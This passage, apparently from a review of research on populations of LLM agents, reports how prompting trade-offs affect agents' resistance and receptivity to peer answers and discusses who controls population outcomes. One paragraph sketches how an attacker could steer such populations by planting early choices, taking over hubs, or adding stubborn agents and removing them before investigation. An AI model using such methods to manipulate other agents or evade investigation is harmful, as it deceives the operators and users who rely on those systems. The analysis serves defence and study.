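Among the five tested prompts that asked for an immediate answer, every one that clearly increased resistance also reduced receptivity. The table shows the changes on MMLU in percentage points.

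| Prompt | Resistance | Receptivity |
|---|---|---|
| Devil's Advocate | +1.5 | −3.7 |
| Question Distillation | +5.1 | −5.8 |
| Empowered Persona | +4.5 | −9.5 |
| Anchored Reconsideration | +4.9 | −10.7 |
| Reflection | +7.9 | −15.3 |

Hussain and Nielbo wrote Anchored Reconsideration to avoid this trade-off. They told models to judge the answers on their merits and to change their own answer only for a reason they could name. This did no better, presumably because a model without independent evidence cannot tell whether a confident peer is right.

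Whether reflection is worthwhile depends on how often the peers are wrong. Suppose an agent would answer 75% of MMLU questions correctly alone, and its peers are equally likely to be right whether or not the agent is. Reflection then improves the agent's accuracy only if unanimous peers are wrong more than about 39% of the time. Among competent peers, it would usually lower the agent's accuracy.

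A better approach may be to give agents a way to check answers, such as looking up a source or using a tool. Hussain and Nielbo expect this to improve both resistance and receptivity, even where reasoning alone does not, but they have not tested it. The effect on a whole population over time is also unknown.

### Who chooses the outcome

Most of this evidence comes from populations in which every agent runs on the same model. A mixed population might be harder to push in one direction, because its members' biases could partly cancel out. It might also have new weaknesses. Flint and colleagues warn that introducing a newly released model could change how easily a population moves from one convention to another.

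An attacker could use the same methods to plant early choices, take over hubs, or add stubborn agents and remove them before anyone investigates. De Marzo and colleagues point out that agents respond to the opinions they see, so a small group that posts constantly can have as much influence as a much larger one. Counting each agent once, however often it posts, would reduce this advantage, but it would not help much on a site like Moltbook, where one person can control many accounts.

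Even a well-meaning operator needs a standard for judging outcomes. Freeing one of De Marzo and colleagues' "misaligned" groups only restores the model's usual preference, which may be wrong or contested. For a factual question, the operator can check the answer. For songs, someone has to decide whether to judge by the agents' taste or the listeners'. For interchangeable names, the operator has no reason to replace a working convention unless the choice affects people outside the population, as a choice between "his" and "her" might.
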